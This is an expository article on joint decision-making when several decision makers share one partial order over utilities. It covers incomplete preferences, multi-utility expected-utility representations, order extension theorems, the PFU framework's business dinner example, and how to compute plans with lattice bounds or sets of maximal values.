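# Joint decisions when several decision makers share one partial order over utilities

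## What does it mean for utilities to be only partially ordered?

In decision theory, a utility is a value that stands for how good an outcome is. The standard theory uses real numbers as utilities. Of two different real numbers, one is always larger, so any two outcomes are either equally good or one is better. Some decision frameworks instead use partially ordered utilities, which means that some pairs of values have no ranking. When several decision makers have to act together in these frameworks, the assumption is that they all use the same scale and so leave the same pairs unranked. Decision theory, game theory and social choice theory (the study of how individual preferences combine into a group's) all address how far this assumption helps a group decide.

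### A ranking with gaps

Suppose that someone scores every option on safety and on speed and writes the scores as a pair, safety first. She counts one pair as at least as good as another when it scores at least as high on both. So (3,1) is better than (1,1), because it is safer and just as fast, and (1,3) is better than (1,1), because it is faster and just as safe. But neither (3,1) nor (1,3) is at least as good as the other, because each scores lower on one count, so the two are *unranked*.

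The rule is transitive: if x is at least as good as y, and y is at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z. It is also reflexive, meaning that every option is at least as good as itself. A relation with these two properties is a *preorder*. A preorder can rank distinct options as equally good, as when two different designs both score (3,1). A *partial order* is a preorder in which no two distinct items are equally good. The rule is a partial order on the pairs of scores, since two pairs that are each at least as good as the other must be the same pair. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021), in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*, note that merging all equally good options into one turns a preorder into a partial order, which is enough for many purposes. Here a decision maker has a preorder over options, and the values on a utility scale have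 a partial order. A decision maker has an *incomplete preference* if the preorder leaves some pair of options unranked.

A *completion* fills the gaps in the ranking and keeps every judgement already made. Adding the two scores gives one completion of the example, in which (3,1) and (1,3) tie at 4 and (1,1) comes last with 2. Counting safety double gives another, with totals of 7, 5 and 3, and counting speed double puts (1,3) on top. Any positive weights on the two scores give a completion, but ranking by safety alone does not, because it ties (1,3) with (1,1) when the original ranking had (1,3) strictly better. Different positive weights can rank (3,1) and (1,3) differently. One pair ranks above another under all positive weights exactly when it does in the original ranking, since a pair that is lower on one score loses under weights that favour that score heavily enough.

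Gaps in a ranking also separate two ideas that coincide when the ranking is complete. An option is *best* if it is at least as good as every other available option, and *maximal* if no available option is strictly better. From the menu (3,1), (1,3), (1,1), the first two options are both maximal and none is best. Sen (2016), in *Reason and Justice*, uses a similar menu to argue that a person can reason well without finding a best option, since she has grounds to reject (1,1) and may take either of the others. He illustrates this with Buridan's ass, which starved between two haystacks because it could not tell which was better, even though eating from either would have been better than starving. Sen's argument seems right for one chooser. Joint decisions are harder because two choosers with the same ranking may each take a different maximal option.

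Two values can have common bounds even if neither is ranked above the other. An upper bound of (3,1) and (1,3) is any value at least as good as both, such as (4,3) or (5,5). The *least upper bound* is the one ranked below all other upper bounds. Here it is (3,3), which takes the higher score on each count. The *greatest lower bound* is (1,1), which takes the lower score on each count. A partial order in which any two values have both bounds is a *lattice*, and pairs of real numbers compared score by score form one. Many partial orders are not lattices. For example, if the scale held only (3,1), (1,3), (4,3) and (3,4), the first two values would have two upper bounds, neither ranked above the other, and so no least upper bound. Even when a bound exists on the scale, there may be no option that achieves it.

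### Unranked is not equally good

The options (3,1) and (1,3) are unranked, but they are not equally good. Making the first option slightly safer gives (3.1,1), which is better than (3,1). If (3,1) and (1,3) were equally good, (3.1,1) would also be better than (1,3) by transitivity, but it is not, because it is still slower. Unlike equality, being unranked is not transitive. Here (3,1) is unranked against (1,3), and (1,3) is unranked against (3.1,1), yet (3.1,1) is better than (3,1).

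Philosophers use the same test to argue that real values are only partially ordered. In Joseph Raz's version, a person could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, and neither seems better. A slightly improved legal career does not seem better than the musical one either, so the original two careers cannot have been equally good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* traces the argument about preferences to the 1950s, citing a hint in Leonard Savage's work and a version that R. Duncan Luce credited to Howard Raiffa.

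Some critics of this argument hold that one career is better or that the two are equal, and that we just don't know which. John Broome and others attribute the apparent gap to vagueness. On their view, "better than" has borderline cases, as "bald" does, so it may be indeterminate whether one career is better than, worse than or equal to the other. Broome also argues that vagueness excludes real gaps, but his argument depends on a principle to which several philosophers have offered counterexamples, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy advises caution about his conclusion. Ruth Chang accepts that neither career is better and that they are not equal, but thinks they are still comparable by a fourth relation, which she calls being "on a par".

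This section can leave much of this open. In the safety and speed example, the gap is there by construction. Chang's fourth relation fits the definition of "unranked", which requires only that neither option be at least as good as the other. The vagueness view is harder to fit. On that view, the truth is more like a set of completions with no fact about which is correct, and a pair is unranked when the completions disagree about it. Economists represent incomplete preferences under risk in a similar way.

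### Lotteries and sets of utility functions

Most decisions have uncertain results. A *lottery* assigns a probability to each of a number of outcomes. If p(x) is the probability of outcome x and u(x) its utility, the expected utility of the lottery is the sum of p(x)u(x) over all outcomes. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that a preference over lotteries amounts to ranking them by the expected utility of a single function u if it satisfies four axioms:

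- Completeness: of any two lotteries, one is at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity, as above.
- Independence: p is at least as good as q exactly when a mixture of p with some third lottery r is at least as good as the same mixture of q with r.
- Continuity: a judgement that holds for mixtures arbitrarily close to some limit also holds at the limit.

Lloyd Shapley and Manel Baucells in 1998, and Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok in 2004, worked out what remains when completeness goes. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2015), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, state the result for a finite set of outcomes. Weaken completeness to reflexivity, strengthen continuity slightly, and the axioms hold if and only if there is a convex *set* U of utility functions such that

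p is at least as good as q ⇔ Σ p(x)u(x) ≥ Σ q(x)u(x) for every u in U.

A convex set contains every weighted average of its members. Lottery p is strictly preferred to lottery q when every function ranks p at least as high as q and at least one ranks it higher. If two functions rank the lotteries in opposite orders, the lotteries are unranked. The preference is complete exactly when a single function can represent it.

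Two functions are enough in the running example if we now treat the scores as utilities whose averages are meaningful. One function gives each outcome its safety score, and the other gives its speed score.

| Lottery | Expected safety | Expected speed |
|---|---|---|
| (3,1) for certain | 3 | 1 |
| Fair coin toss between (3,1) and (1,3) | 2 | 2 |
| Fair coin toss between (3,1) and (1,1) | 2 | 1 |

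The toss between (3,1) and (1,3) is better than the toss between (3,1) and (1,1), because it is equal on safety and better on speed. This also follows from independence, since (1,3) is better than (1,1) and each toss mixes one of them half and half with (3,1). The first toss is worse than a certain (3,1) on safety but better on speed, so the two are unranked. Considering weighted averages of safety and speed as well doesn't change the ranking, because wherever the two functions agree, all their averages agree with them. In the unranked case, the averages disagree with each other. With weight w on safety and 1 − w on speed, (3,1) is worth 1 + 2w and the toss is always worth 2, so the toss is better for w below one half and worse for w above it.

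Allowing lotteries can also rule out options that were maximal without them. If (1.9,1.9) is added to the menu, it is maximal because neither (3,1) nor (1,3) beats it on both scores. But a fair coin toss between those two has an expected score of (2,2), which beats it on both.

Independence and continuity guarantee that a set U of utility functions representing the partial order exists. By independence, a comparison of p with q depends only on the difference between their probabilities, outcome by outcome. The differences that count as improvements or as neutral form a convex cone, because multiplying one by a positive number, or adding two together, gives another improvement or neutral change. Continuity makes the cone closed. A closed convex cone is the region where a set of linear inequalities all hold, and each inequality here is the condition that expected utility does not fall under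 one particular function u in U.

The set U is not unique, though the cone is. Multiplying a function in U by a positive number, adding a constant to it, or including averages of functions already in the set changes no comparison. There is also always a single function, called a completion, that respects every strict preference and every judgement of equality in the original ranking. A member of U may give two options the same value even when one is strictly preferred, as the safety function does with (1,3) and (1,1). Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, use a completion to fix this. They replace each member u with all the functions u + εu*, where u* is the completion (here safety plus speed) and ε is any positive number. Whenever one lottery is strictly preferred to another, every function in the new set gives it a higher expected utility. The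 ranking stays the same, because a lottery with a lower expected utility than another under some u still has a lower one under u + εu* when ε is small enough.

The results are more complicated when there are infinitely many outcomes. *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (Leonetti 2022) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for such representations when the outcomes are countable and each lottery involves finitely many of them, and shows that the same characterization fails for uncountable sets of outcomes. McCarthy and colleagues show that their continuity axiom guarantees a representation when the space of lotteries has countable dimension, but that in every space of uncountable dimension, some preferences satisfy the axiom and have no such representation. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok had already covered a large class of infinite cases by assuming a stronger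 form of continuity. The examples in the following pages all have finitely many outcomes.

### Why allow gaps

Von Neumann and Morgenstern, who founded the theory, called it "very dubious" whether the completeness axiom was an appropriate idealization. In 1962, Robert Aumann gave the first systematic treatment without it. He thought all the axioms were inaccurate as descriptions of people, but found only completeness "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint".

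Danan and colleagues give two reasons for allowing incomplete preferences in social choice. First, people may be undecided. Even after thinking about it, someone may not prefer either the safer option or the faster one, yet not consider them equally good. *Revealed Convex Preference* (2026) offers a reading of the set U that suits this case, in which U contains the functions that the person regards as plausible candidates for her own preferences, and the preorder is the part of her preference she is confident about. Second, everyone may have complete preferences that an observer knows only in part. A planner who has learned that people value both safety and speed, but not at what rate they would trade one for the other, is left with a set of functions, one of which is correct.

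The formula is the same in both cases, but the gaps differ in what would close them. More data will shrink the planner's set, but it may not help a person who is still undecided after reflection. Sen similarly distinguishes "assertive" incompleteness, which is the settled result of reasoning, from "tentative" incompleteness, which further information or thought might remove. He adds that even in the tentative case, a person may have to choose before the information comes in.

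In *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, Nau (2006) mentions disagreement among many decision makers as another source of gaps. If a group ranks one option above another only when all its members do, its ranking will be incomplete wherever they disagree, even if each member's own ranking is complete. Baucells and Shapley (2008) start from this idea in *Multiperson utility*, the published version of the 1998 paper, and give incomplete preferences to coalitions as well as to individuals.

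The two classic theorems on group preference both assume that the individuals and the group can each compare any two options. John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that if the individuals and the group all rank lotteries by expected utility, and the group respects unanimous preferences, then the group's utility is a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, a rule for turning individual rankings into a group ranking makes one person a dictator if it works for every combination of individual rankings, respects unanimous strict preferences, and ranks each pair of options only by how individuals rank that pair.

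## What exactly do decision makers share when they share one order?

For decision makers, sharing one order can mean sharing a utility scale, a utility function, a ranking of outcomes or a completion. A utility scale is a set of values with an order on it. A utility function assigns one of these values to each outcome. The scale and the function together produce a ranking of outcomes, which may have several completions.

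### Scale, function, ranking and completion

Suppose Ann and Ben are choosing between two designs and both score them on safety and speed, as in the earlier example. They agree that (3,1) is better than (1,1). But Ann gives (3,1) to the first design and (1,1) to the second, while Ben does the reverse. They share an order over utilities but have different utility functions, so Ann prefers the first design and Ben prefers the second.

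Sharing a scale is a very weak requirement by itself. If Ann and Ben started with different scales, we could put all her values and all his into one set and leave each of hers unranked against each of his. The result is still a partial order, and both can make every comparison they made before.

People can also share a utility function and rank options differently, because the function assigns values without ordering them. Say Ann and Ben now give every design the same pair of scores. Ann compares the pairs score by score, but Ben looks only at the lower score in each pair. Ann finds (3,1) better than (1,1), and Ben finds them equally good, since the lower score is 1 in both. If they also ordered the pairs the same way, they would agree on the ranking. They could agree on the ranking without sharing the same scores, though, since Ben could double all of his and keep the same ranking.

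Finally, Ann and Ben may have the same ranking but different completions. Both leave (3,1) and (1,3) unranked. If they have to choose, Ann counts safety double and Ben counts speed double, so they pick different designs even though they agree on every comparison that either of them makes.

### One order in the PFU framework

The shared order is an explicit assumption in the Plausibility-Feasibility-Utility (PFU) framework. Pralet, Verfaillie and Schiex (2011) developed this framework in *An Algebraic Graphical Model for Decision with Uncertainties, Feasibilities, and Utilities* to bring many formalisms from artificial intelligence under one set of definitions, including constraint satisfaction problems, Markov decision processes and influence diagrams (graphs of decisions, chance events and payoffs). Plausibilities are probabilities or other measures of likelihood, feasibilities determine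 which decisions are possible, and utilities express preferences.

A *utility structure* is a set of utility values with a partial order ≤ and an operation ⊗ that combines two values into one. The operation has to satisfy three conditions:

- Associativity: (u ⊗ v) ⊗ w = u ⊗ (v ⊗ w).
- Commutativity: u ⊗ v = v ⊗ u.
- Identity: there is a value 1 such that 1 ⊗ u = u for every u.

Mathematicians call a set with such an operation a *commutative monoid*. The first two conditions ensure that the total does not depend on the order in which we combine its parts, and the identity is the total when there is nothing to combine. Gains and costs form a utility structure under addition, with 0 as the identity. So do hard requirements, which are true or false and combine by "and". Our pairs of scores also form one if we add them score by score, with (0,0) as the identity. Pralet and colleagues note that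 improving one part usually improves the combination, but the definition does not require this and their results do not depend on it.

Pralet and colleagues remark that they define only one partial order on utilities and so assume that the decision makers have the same preferences over utilities. Taken literally, this means only that the decision makers share a scale for comparing utilities. But they also share a utility function. A PFU network consists of variables, a graph of their dependencies, and sets of plausibility, feasibility and utility functions. It has no list of agents, and no utility function belongs to a particular decision maker. The operation ⊗ combines all the utility functions into a single global utility, so each outcome has one value and there is one ranking of outcomes.

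Agents appear only in the questions put to the network, called *queries*. A query lists the variables in the order in which agents decide or observe them, with an operator for each. For a decision, the operator is max if a cooperative agent controls it and min if an adversary does. For chance variables, the operator computes an expected utility. Pralet and colleagues also assume that whoever makes a decision knows all earlier decisions and observations. Their main definition of a query requires a complete order on utilities, and they extend the definition to partial orders only under further conditions, including that the order is a lattice.

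A card game illustrates an adversary. Player 1 plays a jack, queen or king, player 2 answers with one, and player 1 plays again, but neither may repeat the card just played. Player 1's goal is for both of her cards to beat player 2's. Player 2 has no separate goal and only minimises player 1's utility. In the formal version, where a player can use the same card twice, player 1 wins by playing the king both times, because the rule stops player 2 from answering with a king and a king beats any other card.

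The use of max and min comes from the formalisms that PFU covers. In a quantified Boolean formula, for example, the question may be whether some value of x makes a condition hold for every value of y. With "true" ranked above "false", this is a maximum over x of a minimum over y. A single order is enough here because there is only one condition, which one side tries to satisfy and the other tries to violate.

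### The business dinner

Pralet and colleagues use one example throughout. Peter invites John and Mary, a divorced couple, to dinner and hopes they will invest in his company. Exactly one of them will come, since the other has to look after their child, and John will be the one with probability 0.6. John will invest $10K if he is still there at the end, and Mary will invest $50K if she is. John leaves if there is white wine, and Mary leaves if there is meat. The restaurant does not serve fish with red wine. John is Peter's best friend, so Peter treats John's leaving as unacceptable and gives it a utility of −∞.

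| Menu | John comes (0.6) | Mary comes (0.4) | Expected utility ($K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meat, red wine | Stays: 10 | Leaves: 0 | 6 |
| Meat, white wine | Leaves: −∞ | Leaves: 0 | −∞ |
| Fish, white wine | Leaves: −∞ | Stays: 50 | −∞ |

If Peter has to order before he knows who is coming, he should choose meat and red wine, which gives an expected investment of $6K. If he knows, he can order meat and red wine for John and fish and white wine for Mary, and the expected investment rises to 0.6 × $10K + 0.4 × $50K = $26K. The extra $20K comes entirely from Mary, because Peter could not please her without knowing who was coming unless he risked John walking out.

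In another version, the restaurant chooses the main course first, then Peter sees who has come and picks the wine. If Peter is pessimistic about the restaurant, the operator for the main course is min and the answer is −∞, because the restaurant serves fish, Peter has to order white wine, and John leaves if he is there. Changing this operator to max gives $6K, because a cooperative restaurant would serve meat.

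All three utility functions, one for John's company and two for the investments, express what Peter wants. John and Mary are the ones with tastes in food and wine, but they are not decision makers in this model. Their presence is a chance variable, and their dislikes appear as rules that predict when they will leave.

### Partly conflicting interests

Pralet and colleagues state that their agents are either cooperative or adversarial. They do not discuss what this excludes, but one can infer from the definitions that agents must either have a common purpose or be totally opposed, so their interests cannot conflict only in part.

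To see this, suppose Peter no longer minds if John leaves, and the restaurant picks whichever of the three menus maximises its own profit. The profits are invented, but the investments follow from the original example.

| Menu | Peter's expected investment ($K) | Restaurant's profit ($100s) |
|---|---|---|
| Fish, white wine | 20 | 1 |
| Meat, red wine | 6 | 3 |
| Meat, white wine | 0 | 2 |

Peter and the restaurant both prefer meat with red wine to meat with white, but they disagree about the fish. If the global utility is Peter's investment, a restaurant that maximises it serves fish and white wine, and one that minimises it serves meat and white wine, but the real restaurant would serve meat and red wine. No other global utility can represent both rankings either, because when two people agree on one strict preference and disagree on another, their rankings are neither the same nor the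 reverse of each other.

We can get around this by treating the restaurant as part of the environment, as Pralet and colleagues do with any decision maker whose behaviour is uncertain. We could then write into the model that the restaurant will serve meat and red wine. But we would have to work out that choice ourselves, because the model would contain a forecast of what the restaurant will do and not its aims.

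A more promising repair is to use tuples with one component for each agent, which we could do because Pralet and colleagues allow compound structures that handle several expected utilities at once. The menus are then worth (20,1), (6,3) and (0,2), with Peter's investment first. If we compare the pairs component by component, one outcome is at least as good as another exactly when it is at least as good for both agents. Economists call a strict improvement of this kind *Pareto dominance*. It rules out (0,2), which is worse than (6,3) for both agents, and leaves (20,1) and (6,3) unranked.

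The pairs now contain both interests, but they don't show which agent pursues which. A restaurant that cares about the second number serves meat and red wine, while one that cares about the first serves fish and white wine. The values and the order are the same in both cases. To predict the choice, we have to list which component each agent pursues, much as game theory gives each player a separate payoff function. Each agent then acts on a complete ranking by a single number, so the partial order no longer guides anyone's choice and only records where the agents agree.

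### Generalized expected utility

The PFU framework adapts an earlier theory by Francis Chu and Joseph Halpern in which decision makers don't need to share anything. In *Great Expectations. Part I*, they divide a decision problem into an objective part and a subjective part. The objective part, or *decision situation*, consists of the possible states of the world, the consequences, and the acts, each of which leads to some consequence in each state. The subjective part includes a utility domain (a set of utility values with a relation on it), a utility function, a measure of how plausible each event is, and operations that generalise the multiplication and addition in expected utility. So if Ann and Ben are in the same decision situation, they have two decision problems, and their utility domains can be completely different.

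The theory covers one decision maker at a time and has no rule for joint choices. It also assumes much less about preferences. The relation on the utility domain has to be reflexive, but it can leave some pairs unranked and need not be transitive, since experiments suggest that people's preferences sometimes aren't. Chu and Halpern prove that every preference relation on acts has a representation of this kind, so we learn nothing about Ann or Ben from the fact that each has a generalized utility. We would learn something only from further conditions, such as requiring them to share a domain and a function.

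Chu and Halpern also give an example in which gaps appear even though utilities are real numbers. Each event has two probabilities, as it might for someone with two expert opinions and no reason to favour either, so each act has two expected utilities. Suppose a bet pays 10 if an event happens and nothing otherwise, and the event has probabilities 0.4 and 0.6. The bet is worth (4,6), and a certain payment of 5 is worth (5,5). If we compare the pairs entry by entry, the two are unranked. Chu and Halpern also consider a second order on the same pairs, which compares only the lower entries and ranks the certain payment higher. So two people can agree on all utilities and probabilities, but one may leave two acts unranked when the other clearly prefers one of them.

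They can also differ in their decision rule, which Chu and Halpern define in *Great Expectations. Part II* as a function that takes a decision problem and returns a ranking of acts. If the choice is between a certain utility of 4 and a fair coin toss that yields 0 or 10, someone who maximises expected utility takes the toss, whose expected utility is 5. Someone who follows the maximin rule, which ranks acts by their worst consequence, takes the certain 4. Both rank the outcomes the same way, so people who share a ranking of outcomes and the same beliefs can still rank acts differently.

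### A partial order as the common core of complete rankings

So far, sharing a partial order has mostly meant that each person has that order, including its gaps. The tuples suggest the reading mentioned earlier, in which each person has a complete ranking and the gaps are the pairs they rank differently. Two classic theorems show that every partial order can arise this way.

Szpilrajn (1930), in *Sur l'extension de l'ordre partiel*, proved that every partial order has a completion without ties. With finitely many options, we can build one by taking an unranked pair, placing either option above the other, adding every comparison that transitivity then requires, and repeating until every pair is ranked. For infinite sets, the usual proof relies on the axiom of choice, so it does not construct the completion (*Order-theoretic models for decision-making*, 2024). Zeller and Stevens (2025), in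 *Order Extension and Szpilrajn’s Theorem*, give a computer-checked proof of a version for preorders.

The theorem also lets us choose which option of an unranked pair the completion ranks higher. Ben Dushnik and E. W. Miller used this in 1941 to prove a stronger result. As Akopian and Gorokhovik state it in *On extension of partial orders to total preorders with prescribed symmetric part* (2011), every partial order is the intersection of all its tie-free completions. In other words, x ranks above y in the partial order exactly when it does in every such completion. One direction follows immediately from the definition of a completion. For the other, *Generalizations of Szpilrajn's Theorem in economic and game theories* (2017) describes how to take two completions that rank each unranked pair in opposite orders, so that the pair is also unranked in the intersection. Donaldson and Weymark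 later proved a similar result for preorders.

A small example has four options, with safety and speed scores of (4,1), (3,1), (1,3) and (1,1). Comparing them score by score ranks (4,1) above (3,1), and both (3,1) and (1,3) above (1,1), but leaves (1,3) unranked against (4,1) and (3,1). There are only three completions without ties, because (1,3) can go above, between or below those two. Each results from some weighting of safety and speed.

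| Weight on safety | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | (1,3), (4,1), (3,1), (1,1) |
| 0.45 | (4,1), (1,3), (3,1), (1,1) |
| 0.6 | (4,1), (3,1), (1,3), (1,1) |

All three rankings agree on exactly the comparisons in the original partial order. So do the first and last alone, since they disagree about both unranked pairs. If Ann has the first ranking and Ben has the last, their common core is the original order, and it stays the same if Cara joins them with the middle ranking. A majority vote on each pair then produces Cara's ranking. If she had Ann's ranking instead, the vote would produce Ann's. The common core is the same in both cases, so it doesn't determine the result of a majority vote.

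The shared order also doesn't show whether its gaps come from indecision or disagreement. If Ann and Ben are both undecided between (4,1) and (1,3), neither has a preference that would justify objecting to the other's choice. If they have the complete rankings in the table, Ann wants (1,3) and Ben wants (4,1), so one of them will be disappointed. The remark by Pralet and colleagues fits the first case, because they assume that the decision makers have the same preferences. A group that agrees on only part of a ranking may have the same partial order and still have a real conflict to resolve.

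Disagreement among only a few people may be enough to produce a given partial order. In *Partially Ordered Sets* (1941), Dushnik and Miller defined the *dimension* of a partial order as the smallest number of complete rankings whose intersection is that order. The order in the table has dimension two. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Dimension of a partially ordered set* cites T. Hiraguchi's 1951 result that the dimension is at most the *width*, the size of the largest set of options that are all unranked against each other.

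Two people are not always enough. Suppose that options score 0 or 1 on each of three counts, which gives eight options, and that we compare them count by count. Then (1,0,0) and (0,1,1) are unranked, so at least one person must put (1,0,0) above (0,1,1). Similarly, someone must put (0,1,0) above (1,0,1), and someone must put (0,0,1) above (1,1,0). No one can do two of these. A person who did the first two would rank (1,0,0) above (0,1,1), (0,1,1) above (0,1,0), (0,1,0) above (1,0,1), and (1,0,1) above (1,0,0), which is circular. The same argument works for the other combinations, so this order needs at least three people. Three are enough because the order's width is also three.

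## How is a joint plan computed when the shared order leaves outcomes unranked?

If Ann and Ben share the same partial order, and so leave the same outcomes unranked, they can plan as a team, but they still have to work out which plans to choose under that order. When decisions alternate with chance events, the usual method works backwards from the last step, but it relies on a complete ranking.

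### Working backwards

In the business dinner example, working backwards gives an expected investment of $26K when Peter knows who has come before he chooses the menu. He finds the best menu for each possible guest, replaces each decision with the value of its best menu, and then averages those values. A query in the PFU framework applies the same method to longer sequences, taking a maximum, a minimum or an expected utility at each step.

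This works for two reasons. One is that the maximum of finitely many completely ranked values is always one of those values, so some option achieves it and we can write that option into the plan. Pralet and colleagues require a complete order because it ensures that an optimal decision rule exists. The other is that improving a part never makes the whole worse. Wilson and Marinescu (2020), in *An Axiomatic Framework for Influence Diagram Computation with Partially Ordered Preferences*, make this a condition: if u is at least as good as v, then u + w is at least as good as v + w, and qu is at least as good as qv for any probability q. On a complete order, it follows that we can maximise before or after adding and scaling:

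max(u, v) + w = max(u + w, v + w) and q · max(u, v) = max(qu, qv).

The proof starts from whichever of u and v is at least as good as the other, so it cannot start if they are unranked.

Some partial orders also fail the condition about parts and wholes. Wilson and Marinescu give an example with utilities known only to lie between two bounds. A cautious person might rank one range above another only if its lower bound is at least the other's upper bound. Then (3,5) ranks above (1,2), but adding (0,2) to both gives (3,7) and (1,4), which overlap and are unranked. Comparing pairs score by score avoids this, because adding the same pair to both sides changes no comparison.

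### The lattice condition

Pralet and colleagues say that they can extend their results to a partial order under two conditions. The utilities must form a lattice, and weighting a utility by a plausibility p must distribute over least upper bounds (lub) and greatest lower bounds (glb):

p × lub(u, v) = lub(p × u, p × v) and p × glb(u, v) = glb(p × u, p × v).

Pairs of real numbers weighted by probabilities meet both conditions, since multiplying two scores by the same positive number doesn't change which is higher. We can then take a least upper bound wherever we took a maximum before, but the result may not be the value of any plan.

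Suppose there are two equally likely states. Ann and Ben see which one has occurred and then choose (2,0) or (0,2). The least upper bound of the two options is (2,2) in each state, so the expected value comes out as (2,2). But there are only four plans:

| Choice in state 1 | Choice in state 2 | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| (2,0) | (2,0) | (2,0) |
| (2,0) | (0,2) | (1,1) |
| (0,2) | (2,0) | (1,1) |
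| (0,2) | (0,2) | (0,2) |

Plans can achieve (2,0), (1,1) and (0,2), all of which are maximal, but none achieves (2,2). The calculation doesn't produce a plan, because neither option in either state is worth (2,2).

The least upper bound treats each score separately, so the whole calculation splits into one ordinary calculation per score. The result, (2,2), combines the best expected first score under one plan with the best expected second score under another. Ann and Ben learn that they can't get more than 2 on either score, but not how close they can come to 2 on both at once. If each state also offered (1.9,1.9), the result would still be (2,2).

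### Minimising for an adversary

When an adversary decides, the greatest lower bound replaces the minimum. If the adversary chooses between (3,1) and (1,3), the bound is (1,1), so Ann and Ben are guaranteed at least 1 on each score. But (1,1) is not a possible outcome, because the adversary can hold one score down to 1 only by letting the other rise to 3. On a complete order, the minimum also shows which outcome the adversary will choose. Here both options are minimal, and the order gives no reason to expect one over the other.

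Relying on the guarantee can lead to odd choices. Suppose Ann and Ben can take (1.5,1) for certain instead of letting the adversary choose. Since (1.5,1) is better than the guaranteed (1,1), the calculation with bounds recommends taking it. But if they let the adversary choose, they get either (3,1), which is better than (1.5,1), or (1,3), which is unranked against it, so they can't get anything their order ranks below (1.5,1). The recommendation makes sense only if they care about securing 1.5 on the first score in particular, and the order doesn't imply that they do.

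The result is a guarantee only if an adversary makes every decision in the query. If Ann and Ben also choose between (2,0) and (0,2), the calculation values that choice at (2,2), which they cannot reach.

### Semiring constraints and algebraic Markov decision processes

According to Pralet and colleagues, the lattice condition brings *semiring constraint problems* into their framework. In these problems, each constraint assigns a solution a value, rather than just being satisfied or violated. The semiring's multiplication combines the values that one solution gets from several constraints, and its addition combines the values of alternative solutions. Adding a value to itself must leave it unchanged, and multiplication must distribute over addition. A value *a* is at least as good as a value *b* if *a* + *b* = *a*, so the sum of two values is their least upper bound.

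So the definition of these problems already contains the bounds that the PFU extension needs. It also has the same drawback. If a problem has two solutions, worth (3,1) and (1,3), its value is (3,3), which neither solution attains.

A Markov decision process moves from state to state, with probabilities that depend on the current state and action, and yields a reward at each step. In *Algebraic Markov Decision Processes*, Perny, Spanjaard and Weng (2005) take the rewards from one semiring and the plausibilities from another, and compare plans by Chu and Halpern's generalized expected utility. Preferences can be complete or partial. For a fixed number of steps, they turn the search for an optimal plan into a path problem on a graph. They then solve an algebraic version of the *Bellman equations*, which express each state's value in terms of the values of the states that can follow it. Pralet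 and colleagues "believe" that other extensions to partial orders would cover algebraic Markov decision processes, but they don't prove it or say that the lattice condition would be enough.

### Carrying sets of maximal values

Another approach is to pass back every maximal value from each step, which avoids replacing them with a bound. Marinescu, Razak and Wilson (2012), in *Multi-objective Influence Diagrams*, did this for influence diagrams in which each utility is a list of numbers, one per objective. Their method needs three operations on sets:

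- At a decision, pool the values of all the options and drop any value that another one beats.
- To weight a set by a probability, multiply every value in it by that probability.
- To add two sets, add each value in one to each value in the other, and again drop any that another beats.

In the two-state example, each state starts with the set {(2,0), (0,2)}. Weighting by one half gives {(1,0), (0,1)}. Adding the sets for the two states gives (2,0), (0,2) and (1,1), which arises in two ways. None of these beats another, so the result is the set of achievable maximal values.

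We need to drop beaten values after adding because a sum of maximal values may not be maximal. Adding {(4,0), (0,1)} to {(1,0), (0,4)} gives (5,0), (4,4), (1,1) and (0,5), and (4,4) beats (1,1). We can safely drop a beaten value early because replacing it with the better value would make any total that includes it at least as good.

Marinescu and colleagues apply the method to a standard problem in which someone has to decide whether to drill for oil. A seismic test beforehand can show a closed pattern, which suggests a lot of oil, an open pattern, which suggests some, or a diffuse pattern, which suggests hardly any. The objectives are a high payoff and low environmental damage, and the test itself costs money and does damage. Four plans are maximal:

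| Plan | Expected payoff | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|
| Test, then drill if the pattern is closed or open | 22.5 | 17.56 |
| Drill without testing | 20 | 14.2 |
| Test, then drill only if the pattern is closed | 11 | 12.78 |
| Neither test nor drill | 0 | 0 |

The calculation with bounds would give a payoff of 22.5 with no damage, a combination that no plan achieves. The set of maximal values shows how much payoff is lost with each reduction in damage, but the decision makers still have to pick a plan.

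Sets also don't always follow the rule (q₁ + q₂)u = q₁u + q₂u, which holds for numbers. If u is the set {(1,0), (0,1)} and both weights are one half, the left side equals u, but the right side also contains (0.5,0.5) because its two terms can use different values from u. Suppose Ann has to choose between (1,0) and (0,1) before a fair coin lands. She can get either value but not (0.5,0.5), which would require one choice for heads and another for tails. A calculation that treats heads and tails separately can add this value by mistake.

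Marinescu and colleagues deal with this by treating two sets as equivalent if every weighted average of values in either set is matched or beaten by some weighted average of values in the other. The rule and the final result then hold up to equivalence. The method applies Wilson and Marinescu's general framework, in which the same is true for a wide class of partially ordered utilities. Because the result is correct only up to equivalence, the computed set can contain values that no single plan achieves. Ann can still get an expected value of (0.5,0.5) by tossing her own coin to decide, so the result is easiest to accept for a team willing to choose between plans at random.

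### How large the sets become

The sets can grow very quickly. Suppose the earlier example has n states, each with a choice between (2,0) and (0,2). A plan's expected value is then (2P, 2 − 2P), where P is the total probability of the states in which it takes (2,0). The two scores always add up to 2, so a plan that does better on one does worse on the other, and two plans are unranked unless they have the same P.

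Suppose the probabilities of the states are proportional to 1, 2, 4 and so on, doubling each time. Different sets of states then have different total probabilities, because every whole number has only one binary form. With three states, the probabilities are 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7, and the eight plans have P equal to 0, 1/7, 2/7 and so on up to 1. With n states, all 2ⁿ plans are unranked against each other, so the width of the order on plans is 2ⁿ. If the states are equally likely, many plans tie and P takes only n + 1 distinct values.

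| Number of states | Maximal values, equal probabilities | Maximal values, doubling probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 10 | 11 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 21 | 1,048,576 |

All of these values lie on a straight line between (2,0) and (0,2). A team could match any of them by randomising between two plans, one that always takes (2,0) and one that always takes (0,2). The method of Marinescu and colleagues doesn't use this, because it drops a value only if another single value is better.

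### Experiments with several objectives

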